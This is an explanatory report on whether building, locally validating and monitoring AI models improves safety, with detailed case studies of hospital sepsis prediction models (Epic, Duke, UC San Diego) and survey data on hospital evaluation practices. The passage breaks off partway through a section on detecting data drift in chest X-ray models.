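# In-house development, testing and monitoring of AI in safety-relevant settings

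## Why organisations build, test and monitor AI themselves

In machine learning, a program derives its rules from example data instead of following rules a programmer wrote. The resulting model takes an input, such as a patient's blood results or a picture from a car's camera, and returns a prediction. Hospitals, carmakers, drug manufacturers and oil companies use such models in safety-relevant settings, where a wrong or missing output can contribute to injury, death or a major accident.

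Using AI in safety-relevant settings is risky because people find it hard to inspect how a model reaches its output, and its performance can fail unexpectedly when conditions change. To improve safety, organisations are therefore often advised to build the model themselves, test it on their own data and monitor it in use. The safety benefit of each practice needs to be considered separately, because an organisation can adopt one without the others. For example, a hospital can test a model that it bought, and a company can train its own model without testing or monitoring it afterwards.

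Many American hospitals already develop, test and monitor AI themselves. In *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*, Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues (2025) analysed a national survey for the US government's health technology office. Among hospitals that used predictive AI in 2024 (models that estimate, for example, a patient's risk of readmission), half used tools they had developed themselves. Some 82% of these hospitals had checked at least a few of their models for accuracy, and 71% had checked all or most of them. After introducing models, 79% evaluated or monitored them, and 58% did so for all or most of their models.

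### From buying to building

In-house development means that an organisation builds or substantially adapts a model for its own use instead of buying a finished product. The boundary is loose because there are many options between building and buying. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) sets out the ways a government can obtain a large language model, the kind of model that produces text. Its scheme also applies fairly well to other organisations and, with some adjustment, to other kinds of model.

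| Route | What the organisation decides | What stays with others |
|---|---|---|
| Send queries to a supplier's model | What to ask and how to use the answers | The model, its updates and the servers |
| Run a private copy of a supplier's model | Where the data go and, often, when the version changes | The model's design and training |
| Configure a bought model with instructions or documents | The material on which the model draws | The model's design and training |
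| Retrain a bought or openly released model on local data | The added training and the adapted model | Much of the original training data and process |
| Train a model from the start | Data, design and training | Computing hardware and many software tools |

Options lower in the table cost more and need more skilled staff, but they give the organisation more control. Retraining, which engineers call fine-tuning, means training an existing model further on a smaller, more specialised set of data. It often starts from an "open-source" model, but Lu and colleagues point out that most models with this label are only open-weight, meaning that the developer has published the numbers that make up the finished model without fully disclosing the data and process that produced them.

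Much of what organisations call in-house probably sits in the middle of the table. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) reports on a 2025 survey of 2,203 US hospitals. Among hospitals with predictive AI, 55% reported self-developed tools. For generative AI, which writes text such as clinical notes, the share was 29%. Richwine and colleagues think "self-developed" most likely means a modified commercial model, such as one that staff have given tailored instructions. They had to infer this because the survey asked who developed the tools but not how. The inference seems safer for generative AI than for predictive AI, because a small team can build a statistical risk score from scratch using its own patient records.

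Building software in-house used to mean writing one's own code and employing a large permanent staff. *The Buy-or-Build Decision, Revisited* (2026) describes how a company that builds with AI today rents models, computing power and development tools from outside providers and pays by use, so it depends on a model vendor whether it buys or builds. Those vendors disclose little. In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Xiong, Liang and Bommasani (2025) scored the developers of foundation models, the large general-purpose models that others adapt, on transparency. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, though the two figures are not fully comparable because the 2025 edition added companies and changed some of the indicators. Training data was among the subjects on which companies were most opaque.

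A hospital that fine-tunes such a model cannot check which kinds of patient were missing from the original data. It also cannot rule out that its test cases were already in that data, in which case a good score might reflect memorisation more than skill.

### Two kinds of opacity

Engineers often call a model a "black box", a phrase that covers two different problems. An interview study from the car and telecommunications industries shows how easily the two are confused. For *An investigation of challenges encountered when specifying training data and runtime monitors*, Heyn, Knauss and colleagues (2023) interviewed ten people for 60 to 90 minutes each. Eight came from five companies, and two were academics who had earlier worked with machine learning in industry. They were asked how they decide what training data a safety-critical model needs, and how they design runtime monitors, which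 are software that checks a model while it operates.

Four of the ten interviewees said they could see only a model's inputs and outputs. One of them, Interviewee F, developed and tested functions for automated driving. F first attributed this limit to the neural network, a type of model made of many layers of simple calculations: "you cannot say anything about its inner behavior". Later in the interview, F gave another reason: "That's because we have a supplier and they don't want to tell us".

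F's later explanation describes supplier opacity, where the user cannot inspect the model because its maker withholds the data, the code or the test results. F's earlier explanation describes model opacity, where even people with full access cannot readily say why the model gives a particular output. A committee of the US National Academies, which advise the government on science, explains why this is difficult in *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025). Training adjusts millions or billions of numbers inside a network. Engineers can see that the network picks out useful features of an image, but they struggle to determine how it defines those features, so they cannot find its blind spots by inspecting the network's internal workings.

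Building a model in-house removes supplier opacity for the parts that the organisation makes itself. It does not in itself reduce model opacity, but the organisation can choose a more readable type of model. Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017), in *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, a study of the safety standard for car electronics, contrast neural networks with models whose parts represent things people recognise, such as "temperature" or "precipitation type" in a weather model. More readable models typically capture less complex patterns.

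Removing supplier opacity makes faults easier to locate, even if the network itself remains unexplained. When a car misbehaved, F's team could not tell whether the system had misclassified an object, planned a bad path or executed a good plan badly. A team with access to the outputs of each stage could at least tell which stage had failed. Heyn and colleagues therefore advise companies to avoid restrictive protection of intellectual property, though they knew of no study that had measured how such secrecy affects monitoring. Their own study is also weak evidence on this question, because contacts inside the companies proposed the interviewees and F is one person. It establishes that practitioners encounter both supplier opacity and unexplained networks, but not how often each is to blame.

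### Robustness

Robustness is how well a model keeps its performance when inputs or conditions differ from those in training and testing. The National Academies describe a drone that learned to fly by trial and error and beat the Swiss drone racing champion by half a second. After a modest change to the track, human champions easily beat it. Such failures have more serious consequences in medicine, where models that learned from the images of particular MRI scanners lose accuracy on other machines. *Moving beyond the benchmarks*, a 2026 paper on evaluating AI in healthcare, attributes most failures of predictive performance in that field to differences between the population used for evaluation and the population treated.

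Developers cannot simply predict how a model will behave in use, because training data covers only some of the conditions the model will meet, and it is hard to tell which. Camera images contain so many pixels that every image is far from every other, so there is no obvious way to measure whether a new image is similar to the training data. Many projects also reuse data that someone gathered for another purpose. Six of the interviewees in the automotive study described a lack of requirements for how varied or complete the data should be. Interviewee F wanted to know how much of the data should show darkness, rain or snow, and had no rule to go by.

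Dangerous situations are rare. Salay and colleagues note that even a training set that represents the world faithfully may contain few of the cases that matter most for safety. A model can also learn a shortcut, a pattern that holds in the data but does not cause the outcome. For example, a model meant to detect a disease might instead learn to recognise the scanner used at the hospital with the sickest patients.

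Developers normally estimate a model's performance on test data held out from development, so that the estimate is unbiased. This guards against models that have merely memorised their training examples. It is a much weaker guide to performance in new conditions because, as Lohn (2020) pointed out in *Estimating the Brittleness of AI*, developers almost always draw the test data at random from the same collection as the training data.

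Even within that collection, a good average can hide poor performance on a subgroup. Suppose a company tests a pedestrian detector on 1,000 images, each with one pedestrian, 950 taken by day and 50 at night. The detector finds 931 of the daytime pedestrians (98%) and 30 of those at night (60%). Its overall score is 96.1%, above the 95% acceptance criterion that the company set before testing, but it misses 40% of pedestrians at night. If half of the pedestrians that the cars meet are out at night, the same detector's overall score drops to 79%.

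Splitting the results by group exposes the problem if someone thought to check that group and it is large enough. Even if the detector had found all fifty pedestrians in the night images, its true error rate at night could still be about 6%. As a statistical rule of thumb, after n independent tests without an error, the 95% upper limit on the error rate is roughly 3/n. By the same rule, showing that errors occur less than once in a million tests takes about three million tests without an error.

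Lohn calculated that a system classifying ten images a second would need to be right 99.999997% of the time to fail only once in a thousand hours, which is the lowest reliability level in aviation. The National Academies committee considers the gap between ordinary model accuracy and the strictest targets "essentially impossible to bridge through statistical learning alone". In both comparisons, each wrong output counts as a failure of the whole system, which is too harsh. Engineers can build a reliable system from less reliable parts by adding independent backups, limiting where the system operates or letting a person intervene. Lohn's experiments also showed AI to be less brittle than it is usually described. Accuracy declined gradually as inputs moved away from the training conditions, sometimes at a rate comparable to that of humans.

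Patients, equipment and habits also change after a model enters use, and this drift can make the model less accurate even if no one has altered it.

### The argument for in-house practice

Nobody can read a model's weak points off its internals, and no single test score settles how it will behave in a new place. The case for doing the work in-house starts from there. It runs through four premises:

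1. Access gives knowledge. People who build a model know its data and limits better than people who buy one.
2. Knowledge allows relevant tests, aimed at the conditions in which the model will work.
3. Tests and monitoring catch failures, before use or soon after they begin.
4. The organisation acts on the failures it catches.

The argument holds only if all of its premises do. Even a model that its builders know thoroughly and test well protects no one if nobody reads its warning, so each premise should be questioned separately.

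Access gives organisations only partial knowledge of their AI systems. The inner workings of outside components stay hidden, and models remain opaque. Builders may also not know their own data. Heyn and colleagues heard of data selection that follows "grown habits" which nobody has properly documented. An engineer who inherits such a data set can open the files but may still be unable to say why certain roads or weather conditions are in it.

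*New study analyzes hospitals' use of AI-assisted predictive tools* (McDill, 2025) summarises a study of 2,425 American hospitals. Better-funded hospitals that developed their own models were more likely to evaluate them for accuracy and for bias, meaning worse performance for some groups of patients, than hospitals that used models from external developers. But money and expertise could explain both the building and the testing. A hospital also may not need to build a model to test it properly. Local validation, which measures a model's performance on data from the place where it will be used, requires the hospital's patient records and the model's outputs, and a buyer can have both. *Bridging AI Innovation and Healthcare Needs* (2025), which draws on work at a Canadian cancer registry, warns that a bought tool may not have been adequately validated for the healthcare system that adopts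 it. Some tests do depend on building the model, such as searching the training data for missing groups, but how much safety these extra tests provide is an open question.

Whether tests and monitoring catch failures depends first on what they measure. Ongoing monitoring means repeatedly measuring a model's inputs, outputs or errors after it has entered use, and responding to bad readings in set ways. Five interviewees in the automotive study struggled to define the measurements. Many models produce a confidence score with each output, but the interviewees could not say how that score relates to whether the output is correct. Monitors also take up scarce computing power in a car, and F reported that passing each detection through a second check lowered the share of real objects that the system recognised.

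A second difficulty is that builders judge their own work. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) likens AI companies that evaluate their own products to companies auditing their own accounts or drug firms approving their own drugs. The comparison favours the paper's own method of independent evaluation, but others share the concern. *FLARE-AI* (2026) distinguishes first-party evaluation by the developer, second-party evaluation by a contractor and third-party evaluation by independent outsiders. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) says outsiders are valuable because they have no commercial or contractual ties to the developer.

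These works are about sellers of AI, and they apply imperfectly to a hospital that builds for its own patients. The hospital has no customers to impress, and it bears some of the consequences when the model fails. But a team that has spent two years on a model will presumably still want it to pass. The California report notes that outside testers need access to the model and permission from its developer, so the most independent people may start with the least knowledge. An organisation can get some of the benefit of outside testing by separating its testers from its developers, or by writing a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that others can examine. In the survey by Chang and colleagues, 74% of hospitals using predictive AI said that more than one body was accountable for evaluating it, but this does not establish that any of those bodies was independent of the people who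 built or chose the model.

Acting on a failure takes authority, time and money. Someone must be able to impose a control, meaning any organisational or technical measure to lower a risk, such as withdrawing the model or limiting its use. Staff may then work around it. CISA and ASD’s ACSC's *Principles for the secure integration of artificial intelligence in operational technology*, joint guidance from American and Australian cybersecurity agencies for operators of critical infrastructure, lists both drift and the bypassing of safety processes among the risks that operators must manage. Hospital surveys reveal little about whether hospitals act on failures, because they count hospitals that evaluate and monitor, and a hospital that records a bad result and carries on counts the same as one that switches the model off. According to the cancer registry paper, an organisation may need to allow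 for the cost of retraining when it first decides whether to buy a model. If it has not done so and monitoring detects a real decline, staff must choose between a model they know to be worse and no model at all.

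## Bought and home-built sepsis models in hospitals

Sepsis occurs when the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. It plays a part in about a third of hospital deaths in the United States. Early treatment saves lives, but the first symptoms are vague and clinicians miss cases. A sepsis prediction model is software meant to catch those cases sooner. It reads each patient's electronic record, typically every 15 minutes to an hour, and combines items such as age, vital signs and laboratory results into a risk score. When the score passes a threshold, the software alerts a nurse or doctor, who has to examine the patient and decide whether to order tests, fluids or antibiotics.

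Some hospitals buy sepsis models and others build them. Researchers have examined both kinds in unusual detail, so sepsis is a good case for studying what hospitals gain by building their own.

### Epic's model at Michigan

Epic Systems supplies electronic record software to more than half of American hospitals. In 2018 it released the Epic Sepsis Model, which hundreds of hospitals later used. The model was proprietary, so a hospital that did not test it had to rely on Epic's own information sheet, which reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83.

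The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) measures how well a model ranks patients. It is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen patient who developed sepsis a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who did not. Random scoring gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. The curve plots the model's sensitivity, the share of sepsis patients it flags, against the share of other patients it wrongly flags, at every possible score threshold. The AUROC therefore summarizes performance across all thresholds, although a hospital has to choose a single threshold to use.

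In 2021 Karandeep Singh, Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan published an outside test of Epic's sepsis score. Their hospital's software had been calculating the score every 15 minutes, so they could compare stored scores with what later happened to the patients. The test covered 38,455 hospital stays between December 2018 and October 2019, of which 2,552 (about 7%) involved sepsis. The score's AUROC was 0.63.

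In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Singh explained the gap between Epic's claimed accuracy and his team's results. Epic had identified sepsis cases from billing codes, which departments and hospitals apply differently. It had also dated the start of sepsis to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. A model developed this way learns to predict which cases clinicians will recognise and when. Singh's team used a definition closer to that of the federal health agencies and excluded scores the model produced after a clinician had intervened. Jercich reports in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that Epic disputed the study. Singh objected to Epic's definition, which he thought was of little use to a hospital that wants early warning, but did not accuse the company of miscalculating.

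The team also measured the model's performance at one alert threshold within the range Epic recommended. Patient Safety Solutions' *EPIC Sepsis Prediction Tool Falls Short* (2021) reports a sensitivity of 33%, meaning the model missed two-thirds of sepsis cases, and a specificity of 83%, meaning it correctly raised no alert for 83% of patients without sepsis. It flagged 18% of all stays.

The model looked worse in the comparison with ordinary care. Of the 2,552 patients with sepsis, it flagged only 183 (7%) who had not received timely antibiotics from clinicians. These are the patients an alert could have helped most.

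### Why only one alert in eight was right

Most of the model's alerts were false, even though it raised no alert for 83% of patients without sepsis. This was because sepsis had a low base rate, meaning that few of the patients tested had it. The counts below apply the Michigan figures to 1,000 hospital stays.

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 23 | 158 | 181 |
| No alert | 47 | 772 | 819 |
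| Total | 70 | 930 | 1,000 |

Of 1,000 patients, 7%, or 70, have sepsis. The model flags 33% of them, or 23, and wrongly flags 17% of the 930 patients without sepsis, or 158. So 23 of the 181 alerts are correct, which is 12.7%, or about one in eight. Singh's team reported 12%, and the difference is due to rounding.

Most of the alerts are for patients without sepsis because they far outnumber patients with it. Even if the model had caught all 70 sepsis patients, its 158 false alerts would have meant that only 31% of alerts were correct. For half of the alerts to be correct while the model still caught 23 patients, it would need a specificity of about 97.5%.

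The low base rate of sepsis also makes a model look better than it is. In the Michigan study, 95% of the patients without an alert did not have sepsis, only slightly more than the 93% among all patients.

With one correct alert in eight, staff who respond only to the first alert for each patient evaluate eight patients to find one case of sepsis. But new scores appear all day. If clinicians re-examined a patient every time the score crossed the threshold, looking for sepsis that would begin within four hours, they would make 109 evaluations per case, according to Patient Safety Solutions. People who get this many false alarms tend to stop responding to them. Michigan paused the alerts in April 2020, early in the pandemic, after nurses reported getting too many, according to *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*.

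### Accuracy before and after doctors suspect sepsis

A later study at the University of Michigan showed how much the measured accuracy depends on timing. Researchers took the scores that Epic's model had produced for 77,000 adult inpatients, nearly 5% of whom had sepsis, and calculated the ranking probability three times with different cut-offs (University of Michigan, *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection*, 2024).

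When the researchers used scores from the entire hospital stay, the model ranked a patient with sepsis above one without it 87% of the time. The figure dropped to 62% when they used only scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis. It dropped to 53%, barely better than chance, when they used only scores from before a clinician had ordered a blood culture, a standard test for infection.

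The likely reason is that the record reflects doctors' suspicions. A doctor who suspects sepsis orders a culture or starts antibiotics, the order enters the record, and the score goes up. The model then appears accurate, but the doctor learns nothing new from the alert. All three figures were calculated correctly from the same hospital's data, but only the last two are much use for judging early warning. A hospital that tested the model on its own patients without considering timing could have arrived at 87% in good faith.

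The model's accuracy also varied between hospitals. It was lower in hospitals with more sepsis, more patients with several illnesses and more cancer patients, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors*.

### Epic's second version

Epic released a revised model in 2022. The original was a logistic regression, essentially a weighted sum of risk factors. The new version combines many small decision trees, and a hospital can fine-tune it on its own past patients' records before switching it on. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested it at four American health systems, all of which had fine-tuned it.

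Across 227,091 hospital stays, the new version's AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, depending on the health system. The original, which the hospitals kept running in the background without alerts, scored 0.65 to 0.84. The new version's AUROC was still 0.80 to 0.90 when the researchers counted only scores from before the first sign of clinical suspicion, so Epic seems to have largely fixed the original's most damaging fault.

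Most alerts are still false. Wong and colleagues set the threshold at each health system so that the model would catch 60% of sepsis cases, and between 13% and 26% of the flagged patients had sepsis. At Michigan, the new version caught 60% of cases, compared with 33% for the original in 2021, with the same specificity of 83%. But the share of correct alerts barely rose, from 12% to 13%, because only 4.1% of the stays in the new sample involved sepsis. The two studies defined sepsis differently, so the comparison is rough.

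The ranking of the health systems also depends on the measure. MetroHealth in Cleveland had the highest AUROC, 0.92, and 20% of its flagged patients had sepsis. Oregon Health & Science University had an AUROC of 0.85, but 26% of its flagged patients had sepsis. Sepsis was more than three times as common there as at MetroHealth.

Differences between hospitals are a strong argument for local validation, even with a better product. The model caught 60% of sepsis cases at a threshold score of 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold, it would have caught fewer cases than it intended, and staff would have seen no sign of this on the screen.

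Some features of the study probably make the model look better than it is in use. Epic advises against relying on scores from the first hour if no blood count is available, so the researchers left out patients who developed sepsis in that window, who made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan. The alerts were also live during the study and may have prompted the cultures and antibiotics that the researchers used to identify sepsis. Sepsis rates stayed in line with earlier years, which makes it less likely that the alerts distorted the results much.

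A model's measured accuracy also depends on how researchers count its predictions. Studies often give each patient a single score, the highest one before sepsis began. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, applied this method to the new version in 31,951 hospital stays and obtained an AUROC of 0.86. When they treated every prediction separately, the AUROC was 0.62, and the share of positive predictions that were right dropped from 14.5% to 4%. Using the highest score shows whether the model ever singled out the right patient, but a nurse looking at the screen needs to know whether the current score means anything, and the lower figures are a better guide to that.

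By August 2025, according to Epic, 95 healthcare organisations with 731 hospitals used the new version. More than 100 organisations were still using the original.

### Models built at Duke and San Diego

Duke Health in North Carolina built its own model because it found no validated one for emergency departments. It had also used alerts that did not work. *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows* (Amusa, Okunola and colleagues, 2026) describes a simpler warning score at two Duke hospitals that produced 175,357 alerts. Nurses ignored 86% of them, and the alerts had no measurable effect on deaths or transfers to intensive care.

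Clinicians proposed the new project in October 2015, and the tool, Sepsis Watch, went live three years later. *Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care* (Sendak, Ratliff and colleagues, 2020) describes the work. A team of statisticians, data scientists, engineers and clinicians designed the model alongside the way staff would use it. The model is a neural network that updates each patient's risk every hour, and its developers used data from 42,000 inpatient stays, according to *Integrating a Machine Learning System Into Clinical Workflows*.

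Alerts go to the hospital's rapid response nurses, who attend to deteriorating patients across the building. A nurse reviews the flagged patient and calls the emergency physician, who must confirm the diagnosis before the patient moves to the treatment list. *Exploring the Potentials of Artificial Intelligence in Sepsis Management* reports that in an emergency department with about 200 visits a day, 14 patients a day met the criteria for sepsis during the pilot and 7 were at high risk.

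Before launch, Duke ran a silent trial, in which the model processed live patient data but the clinicians treating those patients did not see its output. Such a trial can expose faults that a test on old records would miss, such as a laboratory result that reaches the live system too late to be useful. Duke also set up a governance committee, planned the evaluation in advance and arranged three partnerships with research groups inside and outside the organisation to carry it out. Involving outsiders partly addresses the problem of builders judging their own work.

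Sendak and colleagues write that although Duke built Sepsis Watch itself, its clinical leaders accepted a less interpretable model because they put the share of correct alerts first. Like Epic's model, which others have criticised for this, Sepsis Watch takes as inputs antibiotics and tests that doctors order when they suspect sepsis. Duke included them because they improved the model's measured performance. Finding out how much the tool depends on doctors' suspicions would require repeating Michigan's exercise and discarding every score from after the first blood culture.

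Researchers at the University of California San Diego built a model called COMPOSER. It is home-built, but its developers used patient records from Emory as well as San Diego, according to *Mortality and antibiotic timing in deep learning-derived surviving sepsis campaign risk groups*. To make the model more robust, Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues (2021), in *Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say “I don’t know”*, designed it to compare each new patient with the cases it was trained on. If the patient is too different from those cases, or the data look wrong, the software labels the case "indeterminate" instead of issuing a score.

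*Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* (Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues, 2024) describes how the hospital prepared for COMPOSER. Preparations started about six months before launch with surveys and training for nurses. In the silent trial, a team of physicians reviewed the model's output in real time, and the developers adjusted the algorithm in response. COMPOSER went live in two emergency departments in December 2022.

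COMPOSER produced about 235 alerts a month, or 1.65 per nurse. In more than half of cases, the nurse chose the reply saying they would notify a doctor immediately, and nurses dismissed only about 6% of alerts without giving a reason. Earlier tests suggested that about 20% of alerts would be right at the threshold the hospital chose, where the model should catch 80% of sepsis cases. Most of COMPOSER's alerts would probably be false, as with Epic's model, but a nurse who sees fewer than two a month has time to check each one.

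San Diego also planned its monitoring before launch. A dashboard tracks the typical value of every input and shows when one leaves its expected range. Every two weeks staff recalculate the model's sensitivity and its share of correct alerts, and a written plan requires retraining if the results fall below set thresholds. At the time of the paper, they had not retrained the model. The developers have since added a large language model for patients whose scores are hard to interpret. It weighs sepsis against conditions that resemble it, as described in *Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system*.

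A hospital can follow much of this good practice with a model it bought. It can run the model silently, train its nurses and recalculate the model's accuracy every two weeks. Michigan used only its own records and Epic's scores to discover that the original model performed poorly. Michigan could not rebuild the model, whereas San Diego's developers could change theirs after the physicians' review. Fine-tuning, which Epic's second version allows, gives buyers part of that ability.

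The home-built models may well be more accurate. Wong and colleagues note that the AUROC of Epic's second version is generally lower than the figures reported for COMPOSER and Sepsis Watch. But those figures come from separate studies of different patients, and a single model's results vary so much between hospitals that only a test on the same patients could show which model is more accurate.

### Whether patients did better

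Even an accurate model may leave patients no better off, for instance if staff would have treated them just as quickly without it, so it is important that the San Diego study looked at deaths. Boussina and colleagues compared 5,065 sepsis patients from the 705 days before COMPOSER's launch with 1,152 from the 145 days after. They reported that the model was associated with a fall of 1.9 percentage points in the hospital death rate, a relative fall of 17%, or 22 additional survivors.

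The raw figures show a smaller effect. Mortality fell from 10.3% before launch to 9.5% after, a difference of 0.8 points, or about nine deaths. The larger effect comes from a statistical model, which estimated that mortality would have risen to 11.4% without COMPOSER, with a plausible range of 9.8% to 13.0%. Some adjustment is reasonable, because the period after launch ran from December to April and sepsis patients tend to do worse in winter. But the period before launch included fewer than two full winters from which to estimate the seasonal effect, and more than half of the reported benefit depends on the estimate being right.

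A before-and-after study also makes it hard to separate the software's effect from the effects of other changes introduced with it. San Diego trained its nurses, gave them frequent feedback and drew the whole department's attention to sepsis. Boussina and colleagues say that no other improvement programme ran at the same time, but they had no comparison group from the same months because both departments used the model. Mortality fell significantly at only one of the two hospitals.

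Alerts can also change who is counted as a sepsis patient. The researchers identified sepsis partly from blood cultures and several days of antibiotics, both of which clinicians choose to order. If alerts led doctors to treat milder cases as sepsis, the death rate would fall even if the alerts saved no lives. The number of sepsis patients did rise, from about 7.2 to 7.9 a day. However, patients before and after launch had the same typical organ failure scores and the same blood lactate, a marker of severity, so milder cases probably do not explain much of the result.

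Patients got antibiotics sooner when the nurse had promised to notify a doctor than when the nurse had not acknowledged the alert. This is some direct evidence of a real effect, because faster treatment is how an alert should save lives, although nurses presumably also called doctors faster about patients who looked sicker. Overall, the evidence makes a benefit at San Diego likely, but its size is very uncertain.

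There is less evidence for Duke's model, Sepsis Watch. Amusa and colleagues report that after its launch the hospital doubled its compliance with a set of treatments due within three hours. This measures what staff did, and Boussina and colleagues, writing in early 2024, knew of no published results on the model's effect on patients.

The bought model has been tested with the stronger study design. Boussina and colleagues mention a small randomised project at a single centre, in which patients treated with the help of Epic's score gained more days alive and out of hospital over 28 days. Random assignment deals with seasons and changes in staff awareness far better than any adjustment can. One small project does not outweigh the poor accuracy results from elsewhere, but a model's AUROC and its effect on patients are separate findings, since an alert with mediocre accuracy may still help if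 it gets staff to the bedside sooner.

### Whether hospitals that build also check

Michigan, Duke and San Diego are large academic centres with researchers on staff. For other hospitals, the best evidence is the American Hospital Association's annual survey. In the 2023 survey, 61% of hospitals with predictive models had evaluated them for accuracy and 44% for bias, according to an analysis by Paige Nong and colleagues that McDill reports.

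By 2024, according to Chang and colleagues, the shares that had done so for all or most of their models had risen to 71% and 57%. The question was about models "evaluated using data from your hospital or health system", so in principle the answers measure local validation.

In 2024, 2,253 hospitals responded to the survey, a rate of 51%, and the figures on evaluation come from the 1,587 that used predictive AI. Huang, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems*, found that the hospitals that did not respond were more often small, rural and independent. Analysts give extra weight to the small and rural hospitals that did respond, but this cannot correct for differences that nobody measured. Hospitals with nothing good to report about their AI may also be less inclined to respond.

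On accuracy, 15% of respondents chose "don't know", as did 21% on bias and 18% on monitoring. If all of those hospitals did check most of their models, the share doing so could be as high as 86% for accuracy, and 76% instead of 58% for monitoring. But the questionnaire goes to the person who knows most about the hospital's information technology, usually its chief information officer. If that person does not know whether anyone monitors a model, it is hard to see who would act on a bad monitoring result. Huang and colleagues also found that the share of hospitals unsure who had developed their models rose from 1.0% in 2023 to 16.8% in 2024, which makes the count of self-developed models less certain too.

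Hospitals tend to do either all three checks or none. In *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals*, Everson, Nong and Richwine (2025) used the same 2024 survey to count how many of the checks each hospital applied to most or all of its predictive models. About 47% did all three and 33% none. The paper's rates for the individual checks are about five percentage points lower than the government's, probably because it included hospitals whose models run outside the electronic record.

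The breakdown by hospital type in Chang and colleagues' brief allows a rough test of the link McDill reported between building models and checking them.

| Type of hospital, 2024 | Used self-developed models | Evaluated all or most for accuracy | Monitored all or most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of a multi-hospital system | 55% | 76% | 62% |
| Independent | 23% | 41% | 38% |
| Non-profit | 54% | 72% | 56% |
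| Government-owned | 35% | 53% | 48% |
| For-profit | 43% | 83% | 81% |

The comparison between independent hospitals and members of larger systems is consistent with the claim that hospitals that build their own models do more checking. It is equally consistent with the simpler explanation that large organisations have the money and staff to both build and check models. For-profit hospitals do not fit the claim, because they were less likely than non-profit hospitals to use self-developed models but more likely to evaluate and monitor the models they had.

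The change over time in for-profit hospitals is stronger evidence. Between 2023 and 2024, the share using self-developed models fell from 83% to 43%, while the share evaluating most of their models for accuracy barely changed, from 85% to 83%. If building models were what led hospitals to check them, the share checking should have fallen too. The group had only 222 hospitals in 2024, and many presumably belong to a few chains, so decisions at a few head offices may explain the whole pattern. Still, it suggests that hospitals can keep checking their models when they change where they get them.

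The survey figures don't measure how good the checks are. The hospitals reported on themselves, and nobody inspected their work. A hospital that calculated Epic's accuracy over entire stays and got 87% would give the same answer as one that looked only at the hours before a blood culture and got 53%. The survey's wording also lets a hospital count an evaluation done anywhere in its health system, although accuracy can differ between hospitals within a system.

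Good local validation is hardest for the hospitals that most need it. *Moving beyond the benchmarks* cites the cost, expertise and number of patients required. More money cannot solve a shortage of patients. Suppose a 25-bed rural hospital treats 1,000 inpatients a year, 40 of them develop sepsis, and its model detects 24 of those cases. The measured sensitivity is 60%, but with so few cases the true figure could plausibly be between 45% and 75%. Separate estimates for older patients or one ethnic group would rest on even fewer cases and be too imprecise to be useful.

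The paper suggests that similar hospitals pool their test data and that suppliers provide ready-made tools for local validation instead of leaving the work to the buyer. Where neither is possible, it questions whether the hospital should use the model at all.

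## Detecting when a medical model has stopped working well

Validating a model on a hospital's own patients shows how accurate it was for those patients at that time. It is harder to know whether the model is still accurate a year later, partly because it is usually unclear whether or when conditions changed. COVID-19 was an exception because it caused a large change at a known date, and hospitals had data from before and after. Researchers could therefore test monitoring methods on old records to see which ones would have raised an alarm.

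### What can change

Drift comes in several forms, and they call for different repairs.

A model's inputs can change while the disease stays the same. If a radiology department replaces its X-ray machine, the new images may differ in brightness and grain from those the model was trained on. Statisticians call this change in inputs covariate shift.

The outcome a model predicts can become more or less common, which is called prevalence shift. When a disease becomes rarer, a larger share of the model's alerts are false. For example, if a model detects 80% of pneumonia cases and correctly clears 90% of patients without it, a drop in pneumonia from 10% of patients to 4% reduces the share of correct alerts from 47% to 25%.

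The relation between inputs and outcomes can also change, which is called concept drift. Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2022), in *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms*, studied a calculator that estimates a patient's risk of nausea after surgery. During the pandemic, the anaesthesia department changed how it gave anti-sickness drugs. Patients of a given age, sex and smoking history could then have a different risk from before.

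COVID-19 probably caused all of these at once. Cloudy patches in both lungs, once uncommon on chest X-rays, became frequent from March 2020. Patients with other illnesses stayed away from hospital. The patches also presumably indicated a different disease than before.

Staff can make a model worse if they mistake one kind of data shift for another. Recalibration adjusts a model's probabilities to match how often the outcome occurs, which is appropriate when a disease has become more common (prevalence shift). But if a new scanner makes healthy lungs look diseased (covariate shift), raising every probability adds to the error. *Agentic systems in computational pathology*, a 2026 review, cites an experiment in which confusing covariate shift with prevalence shift led to a recalibration that worsened the model's probabilities.

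### Chest X-rays before and during the first wave

Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, used 239,235 chest X-rays of 78,542 adults. Trillium Health Partners, a three-site hospital system near Toronto, took the X-rays between January 2016 and December 2020. The researchers fine-tuned a publicly available neural network on 10,000 images from early 2016. For each X-ray, the network estimates the probability of each of 14 findings, such as pneumonia. The researchers checked its estimates using software that extracts the same findings from radiologists' written reports.

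They then compared four ways to monitor the network:

- Accuracy: the AUROC, averaged over the findings.
- Images: a second network compresses each X-ray into 512 numbers, and a statistical test compares older images with newer ones.
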